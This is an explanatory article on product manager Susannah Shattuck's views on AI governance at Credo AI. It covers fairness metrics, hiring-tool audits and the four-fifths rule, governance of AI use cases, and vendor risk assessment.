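# Susannah Shattuck on putting AI governance into practice at Credo AI

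## Shattuck's career and her definition of AI governance

Susannah Shattuck is a product manager who works on AI governance. She set out most of her public views on the subject while she was head of product at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. She uses "AI governance" to mean the policies and processes by which people in an organization decide how to build, buy and use AI. It serves the broader aim of Responsible AI, which is to make AI systems fair, transparent, safe, private and accountable. These principles are easier to adopt than to apply. A commitment to fairness, for example, doesn't specify what a data scientist should measure or who can stop a launch if the results are bad. Shattuck's posts and talks are about how to work out such details.

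### Career and public record

Shattuck's interest in AI governance goes back to IBM. According to Credo AI's biography of her, *Susannah Shattuck*, she worked on the implementations team for Watson, IBM's commercial AI line, and saw firsthand how much can go wrong in developing a machine-learning model. She later became offering manager, in effect product manager, for Watson OpenScale, software that let business users monitor their models and check them for bias.

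*Making Monitoring AI Bias a Little Easier*, a post she signed at IBM in 2019, describes an update to OpenScale. Users previously had to choose which attributes to monitor for bias, and they could overlook one. The new version detected attributes such as sex, ethnicity, marital status and age, and recommended monitoring them. It also suggested which groups to compare, such as "female" and "non-binary" against "male" as the reference group for sex. Users could change these settings, but IBM had already made part of the choice about what to check for fairness. In her Credo AI writing, Shattuck gave more of that choice to the customer's own engineers, lawyers and managers.

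After IBM she built AI products at X, the experimental lab that used to be Google X, and at Arthur AI, which makes software for monitoring models. She has a BA from Yale and an MBA from Stanford.

Navrina Singh founded Credo AI in 2020 and was still its chief executive in April 2026. Singh (2023), in *Written Statement of Navrina Singh*, told a US Senate forum that the software helps businesses measure, monitor and manage AI risks, and that its market ranges from the world's 2,000 largest companies to small firms. Customers use it to keep track of their AI systems, check them against laws and internal policies, and assemble the evidence for an approval. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the company works with each customer to establish its values and priorities before deciding which tools the customer needs. *Head of Product*, a Credo AI recruitment listing, gives 51 employees and a head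 office in Palo Alto, California.

The same listing names one law and two standards that customers want help with. The European Union's AI Act sets heavier duties for riskier uses of AI. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary guidance on identifying, measuring and managing AI risks. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, covers how an organization manages AI. *Credo AI Launches the Most Comprehensive Governance Solution to Support ISO 42001* (Aldana, 2024) described it as the first standard of its kind to offer certification.

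Shattuck appears to have left Credo AI. Credo AI (2025) advertised for a head of product on 27 October 2025, and by March 2026 a directory entry, The Org's *Susannah Shattuck*, listed her as senior product manager for AI data and governance at Google. That entry is the only evidence for the move, and it gives no start date. She was still head of product in September 2024, when she appeared on a podcast under that title, so the change came within the next eighteen months, probably before the advertisement. Credo AI's work since then should not be credited to her. The 2025 advertisement describes rebuilding the product around AI agents that take over customers' manual tasks, and in September 2026 Credo AI added AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, to its software.

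Shattuck's own published record from her years at Credo AI is small, and most of it is on the company's website. She is the sole author of two product announcements, *Credo AI Product Update* (2022) and *Introducing GenAI Guardrails* (2023), and of two general posts from November 2022, to which colleagues Ian Eisenberg and Catharina Doria contributed. She co-wrote two later posts, *Credo AI’s Participation in IAPP Global AI Governance Conference* (2023) with Lucía Gamboa and Evi Fuelle, and *What everyone is getting wrong about AI Governance* (2024) with Doria and Ehrik Aldana. Slides also remain from her 2022 conference talk, *Building “Responsible AI”*.

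She also spoke in several Credo AI webinars. Three, including *AI Bias Audit* (2023), covered New York City's law on automated hiring tools, and *Building the Guardrails of Generative AI* (2023) covered the company's product for generative AI. The public text for the webinars and the podcast is a summary that paraphrases her views. The two general posts are the best guide to her thinking. Both end with an address for booking a demonstration, and her explanation of why companies need governance is best read with the knowledge that she also ran the product Credo AI sold them for it.

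### The aeroplane comparison

In *What Is AI Governance and Why Should You Care?*, Shattuck (2022) began by complaining that "Responsible AI" and "AI governance" had become buzzwords without an agreed meaning. She defined governance of any kind as the set of policies and processes that guides a system, usually to increase its benefits and reduce its risks. To illustrate, she broke a commercial flight into five components and then identified the same five in an AI system.

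| Component | A commercial flight | An AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The system itself | An aircraft whose parts come from many manufacturers and need regular testing | One or more models, each with its own training data, which need testing singly and together |
| People | Captain, cabin crew, mechanics, air traffic controllers, the engineers who built the aircraft, passengers | Data scientists, engineers, business managers, regulators, users and other people whom the system affects |
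| Tools | Torque wrenches, pressure gauges, altimeters, radar | MLOps software, for building, deploying and monitoring models reliably |
| Data | Wind speed, altitude, position, landing times | Measurements of the system's accuracy, bias and drift |
| Rules | Which checks come before the flight, and when the aircraft counts as ready | Who uses which tools to collect which data, and what decisions follow |

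Shattuck defines AI governance as bringing people together to collect the right data with the right tools, so that they make better decisions about the system. By this definition, a company can have excellent testing software and still have no governance if nobody has decided who must act on a bad result.

Shattuck used "data" to mean data about the system, not the data that engineers train it on, and she listed several standard measures. Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. The demographic parity ratio is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by that of the most favoured group. If a bank approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women is 45/60, or 0.75, and a person has to decide whether that is acceptable. The equalized odds difference compares the model's error rates across groups,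 and the population stability index measures how far the data that a model now receives has drifted from an earlier baseline.

She chose a plane to argue that people can't rely on trial and error with complex systems as they can with simple ones. A catastrophic failure does irreparable damage, she said, so the people in charge have to consider the risks beforehand and listen to everyone with a stake in the outcome.

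That describes some AI systems well, but it fits many ordinary business systems that companies govern less closely. A plane crash is public within minutes, whereas a credit model that turns down too many women produces thousands of refusals that each look plausible, and the pattern stays hidden until somebody computes it. The bank could then reopen the files and repair some of the harm. Measuring a system like that matters more because the harm is hard to see than because it is irreparable. A line in Shattuck's conference slides, "What you can't observe, you can't control," is closer to this argument than the aeroplane comparison is.

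Shattuck herself said that the comparison is limited because engineers have decades of knowledge about planes and nothing like that about AI. She concluded that AI governance should rely less on hard rules and more on oversight that can change with the technology.

This is in tension with her warning about catastrophe, since people often revise a rule after seeing it fail. Much of aviation's rulebook came from accident investigations. Shattuck did not fully resolve the tension; she called the balance between adaptability and standard process "the central challenge of AI governance." Her talk suggests a partial solution, which is to place checks at every stage from design to monitoring so that a team has a chance to learn from failures in testing before they happen in a product.

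The comparison also fails because AI systems, unlike planes, don't all have the same purpose. Everyone knows a plane should get from one place to another safely, but AI systems do many different jobs, so somebody has to say what each one is for before anyone can govern it. Shattuck described goals that grow broader in scope. A business may want only to improve a process and raise profit, it may also want the system to be fair and transparent, or it may go further and try to limit harm to outsiders. Which goal applies depends on the law, technical standards, cultural expectations and above all, in her view, the system's role within a larger system. She therefore insisted that no single scheme would fit every AI system.

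### From a goal to a measurement

Shattuck's example is a bank that develops a system to predict whether a person is creditworthy. The bank wants accurate predictions because it loses money on loans that people cannot repay. In the United States, the law also requires that the system not discriminate by attributes such as race and gender, and that the bank be able to explain to rejected applicants why it refused them. These requirements for efficacy, fairness and transparency define what Shattuck called the acceptable solution space, the range of systems that the bank could properly use.

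The same bank can illustrate four terms that recur throughout her work:

- The **model** is the trained software that turns an applicant's financial details into a prediction.
- The **use case** is where, how and why the bank uses that model, in this instance to decide on loans to individuals in the United States. As Shattuck and colleagues argued in their co-signed post, the use case should determine what the bank demands of the model.
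- A **requirement** is a test result, document or procedure that the system must have before approval. Shattuck (2022), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI*, the second of her general posts, included both technical requirements, such as a minimum level of performance, and process requirements, such as documentation from the development team.
- A **control** is a measure that reduces a stated risk. If the bank also ran a chatbot for applicants, a filter that blocks harmful answers before anyone reads them would be a control; Shattuck gave filters of this kind as an example in her 2023 product announcement.

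The example does not address what to do when the goals conflict, as they do if the most accurate model is also the least even-handed. The conference slides offer two different approaches. The first is to look for the best-performing model that meets the requirements. The bank would set a minimum parity ratio of, say, 0.8, reject every model below it, and choose the most accurate of the rest. The second is to include Responsible AI metrics in the objective function, the quantity that training tries to maximize. If the bank maximizes accuracy plus some weight times the parity ratio, a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh a loss of fairness. Where the law sets a minimum, only the first approach is safe, though a weighted objective may help engineers find models that meet it. The slides are stricter about explainability. If regulation requires it, a team should not waste time on a "black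 box" model, one whose workings people cannot explain.

Shattuck uses the term "operationalization" for taking an abstract aim, such as a transparent, fair and effective system, and defining the measurements and actions that will represent it. She broke the work into four steps (alignment, assessment, translation and mitigation), and every choice of policy or measure in that process makes the aim more concrete.

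Operationalization can also narrow the aim. Shattuck compared it to setting key performance indicators, the targets a business uses to track its progress, and conceded that both can be useful but imperfect. An indicator may miss something important about the objective, and people may notice only with time. The bank, for example, could approve men and women at identical rates and report a perfect parity ratio while charging the women higher interest. She recommended continuing to revise the measures as new information comes in.

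That helps when a measure leaves something out. It helps less with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. A team that needs a certain ratio for approval has a reason to find the test that yields it, and revision helps only if someone outside the team is checking. Her post does not address this problem.

By 2024 she was also talking about how much risk a company should accept. Her interview with the technology analyst Maribel Lopez, *Responsible Ai and Governance with Credo AI* (AI with Maribel Lopez), covered the difference between a Responsible AI strategy and AI governance. The published summary does not explain the difference, but one reading consistent with her earlier writing is that strategy is the choice of aims and of which uses of AI to permit, while governance is the policies and processes that put those choices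 into effect. On this reading, a company without a strategy could run its governance checks diligently without having decided what they are for.

According to the same summary, she held that eliminating all risk is neither possible nor practical, and that a good strategy leaves room for low-risk uses. This is more relaxed in tone than the 2022 post, which warned of irreparable damage to society if people failed to govern AI properly. The two positions are compatible if a company applies the most scrutiny to systems whose failure it could not undo and lighter checks to the rest. Somebody then has to sort the uses by risk before launch, and a mistake there matters more than most because a dangerous system labeled low-risk will also get the lighter checks.

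## How a principle becomes a requirement, a test and a decision

In the second of her November 2022 posts, Shattuck divided AI governance into what she called alignment, assessment, translation and mitigation. The people responsible for a system first agree on the requirements it must meet (alignment). They then gather evidence about whether it meets them (assessment), put the evidence into a form that decision-makers can understand (translation), and act on it (mitigation). She described the process as both linear and iterative. For example, if engineers retrain a model to fix a bias, the old test results no longer apply and they have to assess it again.

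In a 2022 talk at the Data Council conference, Shattuck showed where these steps fall in a project. She split development into seven stages: idea, design, data, training, validation, deployment and monitoring. A team starts by reviewing the use case and agreeing on requirements, then assesses the dataset and the model. A risk and compliance review follows, along with disclosures such as model cards, short documents on what a model is for and how well it performs. Audits continue after launch.

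Shattuck advises teams to include Responsible AI measures in the training objective and to rule out unsuitable types of model early. They can do this only if they know the requirements before training starts. If a bank's lawyers first mention the duty to explain refusals after engineers have trained a black-box model, the engineers may have to start again.

### Agreeing on requirements

During alignment, engineers, who know what they can measure, work with legal, business and ethics staff, who know what matters in the setting. In her talk, Shattuck also wanted teams to invite the groups a system affects to help design it. The participants start from the use case, the law and the likely harms, and should finish with a list of technical and process requirements and a plan for testing them.

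Engineers often do this work alone. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) outlines a standard procedure from the research literature in which engineers specify the fairness conditions themselves, and notes that choosing the right measure for a given application is hard. Credo AI's *Better Together*, an unsigned company post, argues that engineers should not do it alone, because they can measure a disparity but need guidance from others on whether it is a problem and how urgently to fix it.

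Alignment can also fail because a team starts measuring before it has settled what the principle means. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) argues that researchers have put much of their effort into operationalizing unfairness and have neglected to define it in context first. A team that does the same can get a consistent number without knowing what it measures.

### Two definitions of fairness

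Shattuck used hiring and cancer detection to illustrate the problem. For a hiring algorithm, she wrote, a company may define fairness as parity of outcomes, because it wants to select women and men at similar rates. That definition is meaningless for a system that detects breast cancer, since women get the disease far more often than men. Fairness in that case means the system performs equally well for each group.

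Suppose, as an invented example, that a hiring tool selects 41 of 200 women (20.5%) and 50 of 200 men (25%). The demographic parity ratio is 0.205/0.25 = 0.82. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure puts a group at a substantial disadvantage. The tool narrowly passes because its ratio is just above that threshold.

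Now suppose that a cancer tool screens two groups of 1,000 people, again with invented results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with cancer | 40 | 40 |
| People flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Cancers found | 36 | 28 |
| Cancers missed | 4 | 12 |
| False alarms | 14 | 22 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 70% |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% | 96.6% |

The tool flags 5% of each group, so its demographic parity ratio is a perfect 1.0, but it misses three times as many cancers in group B.

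The last row of the table shows that after choosing parity of performance, the hospital must still choose which measure of performance to compare. Shattuck wanted a cancer system to be "as accurate as possible" for every group. That is sensible in the everyday sense of "accurate", but as a technical requirement it would hide the problem. Most people in both groups are healthy, and each healthy person the tool doesn't flag counts as a correct result, so the two accuracy figures are less than two points apart. The hospital needs to compare the groups' detection rates instead.

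Teams do make this kind of mistake. In the interviews for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), some AI practitioners described group measures such as statistical parity and equalized odds, while others inferred fairness from general measures such as accuracy. "No metrics... only accuracy," one practitioner said. Some had made only informal checks, or none.

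In hiring, equal selection rates don't show that the tool picks good workers, since a lottery would also produce a ratio close to 1. An employer ought to care about parity of performance as well, but this is hard to measure because rejected applicants never get to show how well they would have done the job, whereas a missed cancer usually comes to light eventually. Employers therefore use parity of outcomes partly because it is easier to measure.

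### Gathering evidence

In assessment, engineers and data scientists test the model and its data against the requirements. Shattuck insisted that these tests were only part of the work. Somebody should also review the team's analysis of harms and benefits, check that users have the documentation they need, and try out the system's explanations on the people it affects. The assessment produces evidence of where the system meets its requirements and where it falls short.

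Credo AI built a tool for the technical part. Lens was an open-source package in Python, the programming language that most data scientists use. Puletti (2023), in *Credo AI Lens™*, a post by one of Shattuck's colleagues, gave five areas that it covered:

- equality of outcomes between groups
- fairness, including whether performance differs by group and whether another item in the data acts as a proxy for a sensitive attribute, as a postcode may for race
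- performance on measures that the user chooses, with results for each group
- explainability, meaning how much each input contributes to the model's predictions
- descriptive statistics about the dataset

Shattuck's 2022 slides also list tests of language models for toxicity, profanity and verbosity.

An engineer gave Lens a model and some test data, selected the assessments and ran them with a few lines of code. In Puletti's example, Lens measures the precision, recall and equal opportunity of a model that predicts credit defaults. Equal opportunity compares the share of true cases that a model finds in each group, so the invented cancer tool would have a gap of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Lens could calculate the gap, but somebody had to request the right measure and decide how large a gap was tolerable. On Credo AI's paid platform, that information came from a policy pack, the company's name for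 a law, standard or internal policy rewritten as a list of requirements. The pack specified which tests Lens should run, and the platform turned the results into reports.

Credo AI no longer develops Lens in public. According to RepositoryStats' *credo-ai / credoai_lens*, the company had archived the project on GitHub by January 2025, which made the code read-only. The last release was in May 2023. The OECD's *Credo AI Lens*, an entry in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, still did not mention the archiving in April 2026. Puletti had argued that no trustworthy assessment tool should exist without full transparency. Outsiders can still read the archived code, but it may tell them little about how Credo AI's product tests models today.

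Even good software can't compare groups unless the team knows who belongs to which, and many organizations don't collect that information or don't give it to their engineers. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million job applications that went through one vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Only 40% of the applicants had reported their race. The researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported it, and expect that they undercounted the adverse impact as a result.

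### From evidence to a decision

In Shattuck's third step, technical, legal and business experts turn the evidence into governance artifacts for different readers, because many of the people who decide about a system can't interpret the raw results. She wrote that a business owner or lawyer may struggle with a precision of 0.96 or a demographic parity ratio of 0.82. An internal team might get a dashboard of passed and failed requirements, a regulator might get a plain-language report, and a legal department might get an audit certified by an independent auditor.

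Of these, the dashboard carries the most risk, because it can make a weak result look firm. It would show the invented hiring tool's ratio of 0.82 as a pass, but if the tool had selected two fewer women, the ratio would have been 0.78, a fail. A standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.57 to 1.18, so the data is compatible with both a severe disadvantage to women and a slight advantage.

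A significance test gives the same warning. Bommasani and colleagues divided the difference between two selection rates by its standard error, the amount by which such a difference typically varies by chance. With a combined selection rate of 91/400, or 0.2275, the calculation for the hiring tool is:

z = (0.25 − 0.205) / √(0.2275 × 0.7725 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 1.07

A value of at least 1.96 would count as statistically significant. At 1.07, chance could easily explain the gap.

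If every number were 100 times larger, the tool would select 4,100 of 20,000 women and 5,000 of 20,000 men. The ratio would still be 0.82, but z would rise to about 10.7, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. Under the federal rule, a ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may look at evidence from a longer period or from similar uses elsewhere, according to the regulation quoted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022). A dashboard that shows only whether the ratio exceeds 0.8 leaves all of this out. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes such fixed thresholds as typical and notes that researchers have begun to use confidence intervals and hypothesis tests to address their limits.

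In the mitigation step, people act on the results. Shattuck's technical examples are retraining a model on more balanced data to reduce bias and retraining it on adversarial examples to make it harder to attack. Her other examples are ways for users to report errors and for people to challenge decisions about them. For the cancer tool, engineers could also lower the score at which it flags somebody, so that it would find more cancers but raise more false alarms. Doctors and patients are better placed than engineers to judge whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

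Shattuck called mitigation "a team sport," which is true of the work, but she doesn't say in her post who decides if the product manager wants to launch and the lawyer doesn't. Her examples of mitigation also don't include cancelling or withdrawing a system. She was a little more definite in her talk, where she told teams to decide in advance who is responsible for fixing problems. A company would also need to name someone who can stop a launch, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch going ahead.

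### Who sets the threshold

Shattuck acknowledged that most use cases have no clear standards or benchmarks. Even experts, she wrote, find it hard to choose a minimum score for fairness or for resistance to attack, or to say how detailed an explanation must be. Under her process, the people who take part in alignment make these choices. They know the use case best, but most of them work for the company that wants to use the system, and they may already know roughly what score it will get. It would help to write down the threshold and the reasons for it before testing starts, and to have someone outside the project approve them.

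*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) describes how vendors of hiring assessments adopted the four-fifths rule from federal guidelines as a design constraint. An employer can legally defend a disparity by showing that business necessity justifies it, but may still lose if it could have avoided the disparity. Vendors aimed to spare their customers from having to make that defense by keeping the ratio of selection rates between groups above 0.8 from the start.

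Under the same guidelines, an employer needs to validate a selection procedure, which means showing that it is relevant to the job, only if the procedure has a disparate impact. An employer whose tool passes the fairness test therefore has less legal reason to find out whether the tool works.

The federal basis for the 0.8 threshold is also in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional, partly because they press employers to make decisions based on race. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the commission had since sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines for review. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*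 (2026), the opinion does not amend the federal employment discrimination statute or end private and state-law claims. Employers therefore still have reason to measure disparities, but those that took 0.8 as given may have to justify the threshold themselves.

### What a passed test leaves open

Even with an agreed threshold, the result can depend on whether a company applies it to all applications together or to each position separately. Across all the pymetrics applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of about 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues also tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. After correcting for false positives from running many tests, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions. About a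 quarter of all applications from Black candidates went to those positions.

The company pymetrics aimed to remove bias from every model it produced. In a study that it funded, outside researchers confirmed that it had trained the seven models they inspected to avoid adverse impact. Some of its models still had an adverse impact on real applicants. A likely reason is that the people who apply for a particular job differ from the people in the data a company tunes its model on. If so, training for fairness, as Shattuck advised, is still worthwhile, but it can't replace the audits after launch that she also recommended.

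A more basic problem is that a model can treat groups equally while predicting the wrong thing. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) cites a healthcare algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their medical needs and systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients. A team could check that such an algorithm predicts costs equally well for each group and never notice that cost was the wrong target. The paper proposes a statistical test of whether a model predicts its intended outcome as distinct from another one, and recommends such a check alongside fairness tests. In Shattuck's process, this problem belongs in alignment, because a team that picks the wrong target there will test against it in every later step.

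Shattuck had conceded that a measure can miss part of its aim. Her colleague Eisenberg (2023), in *Credo AI DS head on operationalizing responsible AI*, applied the point to fairness, noting that a good score for disparate impact is only one way to operationalize it. Social scientists have long studied whether a measurement captures what it is meant to, which they call validity. *Position* (2025) applies their methods to generative AI and sets out several kinds of evidence that a team can look for. Some of it needs no statistics, since anyone can ask whether a measure looks reasonable or leaves out part of the concept. This supports Shattuck's view that people other than engineers should help choose the requirements.

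### Transparency before standards

Shattuck argued that while thresholds are missing, transparency has to come first. While AI governance is immature, she said, the most useful thing an organization can do is publish what it has decided to measure, why, and what the results were. She expected companies to converge on the best practices over time, as they had in cybersecurity, and standards to follow.

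This order is reasonable because nobody can set a sensible benchmark for hiring tools without knowing how existing tools score. But convergence has been slow, and three years after her post, some practitioners in the 2025 interviews used formal fairness measures while others used nothing. Companies also have little reason to publish bad scores, and people outside a company can't learn from scores kept on an internal dashboard.

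pymetrics did publish. Its researchers had already reported selection rates for many demographic groups and found no differences that would prompt scrutiny under US employment law, and Bommasani and colleagues got similar results when they pooled the data in the same way. They could find the disparities in individual jobs only because pymetrics gave them the application records, under an agreement that left it no veto over the research. Companies that follow Shattuck's advice would need to provide that kind of access too, because a published average can be correct and still hide the cases that matter.

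## Governing each use of AI, including AI bought from others

The employers that screened applicants with pymetrics had bought their hiring models from a vendor. A buyer usually can't retrain such a model and may learn little about how it works. Much of what Shattuck wrote in 2023 and 2024 is for companies in this position. They became more common once businesses began paying to use large language models, the systems that generate text in products such as ChatGPT. She advised them to govern each use case, because a company decides where and how it uses a model even when it doesn't control the model itself.

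### The argument for a separate process

Large companies already have procedures for privacy, cybersecurity and data management. Banks also practise model risk management, in which specialists check that a quantitative model is sound and keep checking it while it is in use. In June 2024 Shattuck and colleagues argued that a company could not adapt one of these processes for AI governance.

Their first reason was that each existing process covers only part of an AI system. Privacy teams look after data while model risk and MLOps teams look after models, but nobody has the job of judging the use case. Gamboa and colleagues, in the 2023 post that Shattuck co-signed, gave the example of a face recognition model, which carries fairly little risk when it unlocks a phone but threatens civil liberties when police use it for surveillance.

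The flexibility of third-party AI was another reason to govern each use separately. Companies used to train most models themselves, each for one purpose. A third-party model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 can help employees search internal documents and also help doctors evaluate patient data and make diagnoses. Shattuck and colleagues said that these two systems need very different requirements and guardrails, though they didn't list them. The search tool should presumably show employees only the documents they have permission to read. The diagnostic tool would need tests of how many cases it misses in each group of patients, and a doctor who can overrule it. Reviewing GPT-4 once, as a model, would not establish these requirements.

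They also argued that AI governance needs to connect to more tools than any existing process does. Teams may document a system in Confluence, plan it in Jira and measure it with monitoring software, while the privacy and security departments keep their own records. If governance software collects the evidence automatically, engineers don't have to upload it. Finally, older procedures leave out risks specific to AI, such as chatbots inventing facts or reproducing copyrighted text.

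*Better Together*, an unsigned Credo AI post from late 2022, had already separated governance from MLOps. MLOps begins after somebody has decided to build a system, while governance includes deciding what to build. The post presents the two as dependent on each other. MLOps tools supply test results and a record of model versions, and governance supplies the thresholds. Its writer mentions having worked in both fields, which fits Shattuck's career but doesn't establish that she wrote it. It is safest to attribute the post to Credo AI, which introduced it in a newsletter as the company's "expert opinion".

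### Extending the processes a company already has

If older procedures omit some AI risks, such as invented facts and biased decisions, a company could add these to the risks it already tracks without building a separate process. The point about links to other tools is also weaker than it looks, because governance software can collect evidence from privacy and security teams only if those teams keep doing their work.

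In its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), NIST agreed with much of the diagnosis, listing harmful bias, generative AI and third-party AI among the problems that earlier guidance could not adequately handle. But it recommended that organizations manage AI risk as part of their wider risk management, alongside cybersecurity and privacy, partly for efficiency. ISO likewise says companies can integrate ISO/IEC 42001 with the standards they already follow for quality and information security.

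The case for extension is even stronger in security. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) said in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* that the controls for AI systems would "largely be similar to those required for any type of software." They proposed that an organization identify the use case, assess its security risks, choose controls and then see which of them it already has. One of their examples was model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model to make it misbehave. Ordinary limits on who may change software and checks for tampering already offer some protection. This method starts from the use case, as Shattuck wanted, and builds on existing controls, but it assesses only security risks, so it wouldn't reveal that a secure hiring model disadvantages women.

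Shattuck and colleagues also claimed that model risk management can't set different requirements for different uses of the same model and works poorly for third-party models. The Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators have since addressed both points in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued in April 2026. The guidance tells banks to consider a model's purpose and use, and warns that even a sound model can be high-risk if a bank misapplies it. It says a bank that extends a model to a new use should consider analysing that use separately. It also has a section on vendors' models.

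However, it excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, so it would not cover GPT-4 in either of the 2024 examples. For those systems, the regulators refer banks to their existing risk management and governance practices. According to a commentary in American Banker, this leaves bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves.

Companies have been extending their existing programmes to cover AI. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of more than 670 people that the privacy association IAPP ran in spring 2024, shortly before Shattuck's post. It found no clear best practice on whether AI governance should have its own team. Organizations that built on their privacy programmes commonly added questions about AI to assessments they already used. Where the privacy department led the work, 67% of respondents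 were confident that they could comply with the EU AI Act, significantly more than elsewhere. The survey measured respondents' confidence, not whether their organizations could comply, and because a privacy association ran it, it may have reached companies whose privacy teams are unusually strong.

Credo AI sells governance technology, but in the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, which it published jointly with the IAPP, more respondents cited poor understanding of AI as an obstacle to governing it (49%) than missing or ineffective governance technology (28%). The report also found that 27% of respondents said their organization had failed to integrate AI risk with its other risk management, a problem that a separate process for AI could make worse.

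Shattuck and colleagues were right that a privacy review or model review can't govern each use of AI without changes. But they gave no example of a company that had tried to extend one and failed, and they ended by recommending Credo AI's platform. An extended review could work if someone examines the use case as a whole and has the authority to refuse it. A bank that already keeps an inventory of its models has more to build on than a retailer that has never tested a model.

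### From a registry entry to a report

In Credo AI's software, governance starts when somebody enters a use case in the AI registry, the central record of an organization's AI uses. Shattuck (2023) described in *AI Registry* how a product owner or data scientist records where and how the company uses the system. The software uses this description to suggest risks and business impacts, which a governance, compliance or privacy lead can accept or change. It also recommends policy packs.

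The software then collects evidence from documents and technical tools and checks it against the requirements in those packs. In Credo AI's *AI Governance 101* (2023), a webinar where Shattuck spoke, the later steps were to assign someone to fix each shortfall and to monitor the system for new ones. Templates turn the evidence into reports. According to Credo AI's *Create Artifacts for Audit*, the platform also records each governance decision so a company can later audit its own process.

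Some organizations have thousands of AI use cases, too many for most to examine closely. In *What Are AI Use Cases?*, Shattuck (2024) recommended a short intake form that sends low-risk uses through a light process and holds the others for closer review. She counted a use as high-risk if it greatly affects people's lives, livelihoods or access to essential services, as a credit model does, or if it poses a serious risk to the business, as a customer-facing chatbot may. She wrote that uses of the first kind tend to need legal and regulatory oversight, while business risks are more for managers to judge, and companies differ in how much of that risk they accept.

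She also saw the form as a way to win over colleagues who are sceptical of governance, since it takes them little effort to fill in. But a form with fewer questions gives the software less information. A manager who registers a hiring tool as "document search for CVs" may never see the requirements for hiring. The registry also misses any tool that nobody registers. In the Credo AI post *Why Third-Party AI Risk is the Hardest Governance Problem to Solve*, Sanders (2026) reported that 65% of the senior leaders surveyed thought it critical to be able to discover such unapproved tools, known as shadow AI.

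### Buying a hiring tool

In March 2023 Credo AI extended the process to products that its customers hadn't built. Shattuck (2023), in *Vendor Risk Assessment Portal*, argued that purchasing departments check vendors for security and privacy but often overlook risks specific to AI. Her example was a hiring tool that an employer wants to check against New York City's law on automated hiring:

1. The employer enters the tool in its registry, alongside the systems it built itself.
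2. It applies the policy pack for the New York law.
3. The vendor receives an email with a link to the portal, where it must supply evidence that the tool meets the pack's requirements.
4. The employer uses that evidence to generate reports and dashboards, and decides whether to buy.

This makes the vendor responsible for proving its claims, ideally while the employer can still decide not to buy. It also lets the employer compare competing vendors by their answers to the same questions.

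Shattuck described three unnamed customers. A large company had found possible legal problems with its HR vendor, which the parties were working to resolve. Another was examining face recognition vendors for bias, and a government contractor was deciding whether a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology met its ethical principles. These are Credo AI's own accounts, and none includes test results or a final decision.

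OECD's *Credo AI Policy Packs* (2024), a catalogue entry on the company's product, gives the seller's account of a fuller case, in which a hiring start-up used the software to comply with the New York law within two months. Credo AI both supplied the platform and reviewed the assessment, so it had an interest in the product's success. The entry does acknowledge that the demographic information applicants gave the start-up can be incomplete or unrepresentative.

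### What a buyer can learn without seeing the model

A vendor's test results show how its tool performed on data the vendor chose. If the vendor pools results from all its customers, the average can hide adverse impact in particular jobs, as it did with pymetrics. The vendor could upload that average in good faith, and an employer would not be warned of a problem in its own hiring.

The employer can find this out without inspecting the model, by running the tool on past applicants before buying it and calculating selection rates from its own records afterwards. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve recommends much the same for banks. It acknowledges that a vendor may withhold code, data and methods, but still considers it sound practice to understand the vendor's model, validate it and compare its output with real outcomes.

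Sanders pointed out that buyers can't audit a vendor's training data, often can't explain a particular decision, and may not know when the vendor has updated the model. To detect changes, an employer could rerun a fixed set of test applications every month. If the scores moved by more than the tool's normal variation, something would have changed, though the employer would have to ask the vendor what. It would also help if the contract required notice of updates or gave the buyer a right to new test results.

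The vendor may also depend on AI from a third company, which privacy lawyers call a subprocessor if it handles data on the vendor's behalf. LaCasse's *How shadow AI and hidden subprocessors are challenging governance and compliance efforts* reported on a 2026 review of 2,400 business software providers that advertise AI features. In 63.6% of cases, the provider's data protection documents did not disclose processing by another AI company. A hiring vendor could therefore pass the employer's review while sending CVs to a language model the employer doesn't know about.

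DataGrail, which carried out the review, sells privacy software, so it benefits from concern about the problem. Its figure measures missing disclosure, not how often anyone came to harm. Its chief executive also thought some vendors probably don't know everything their own suppliers do, so even an honest answer could be incomplete. Elena Maran, an AI governance consultant whom LaCasse interviewed, advised buyers to ask vendors explicitly about subprocessing and the technology behind it. The portal would be a convenient place to ask, but a buyer would still want an independent check on the reply.

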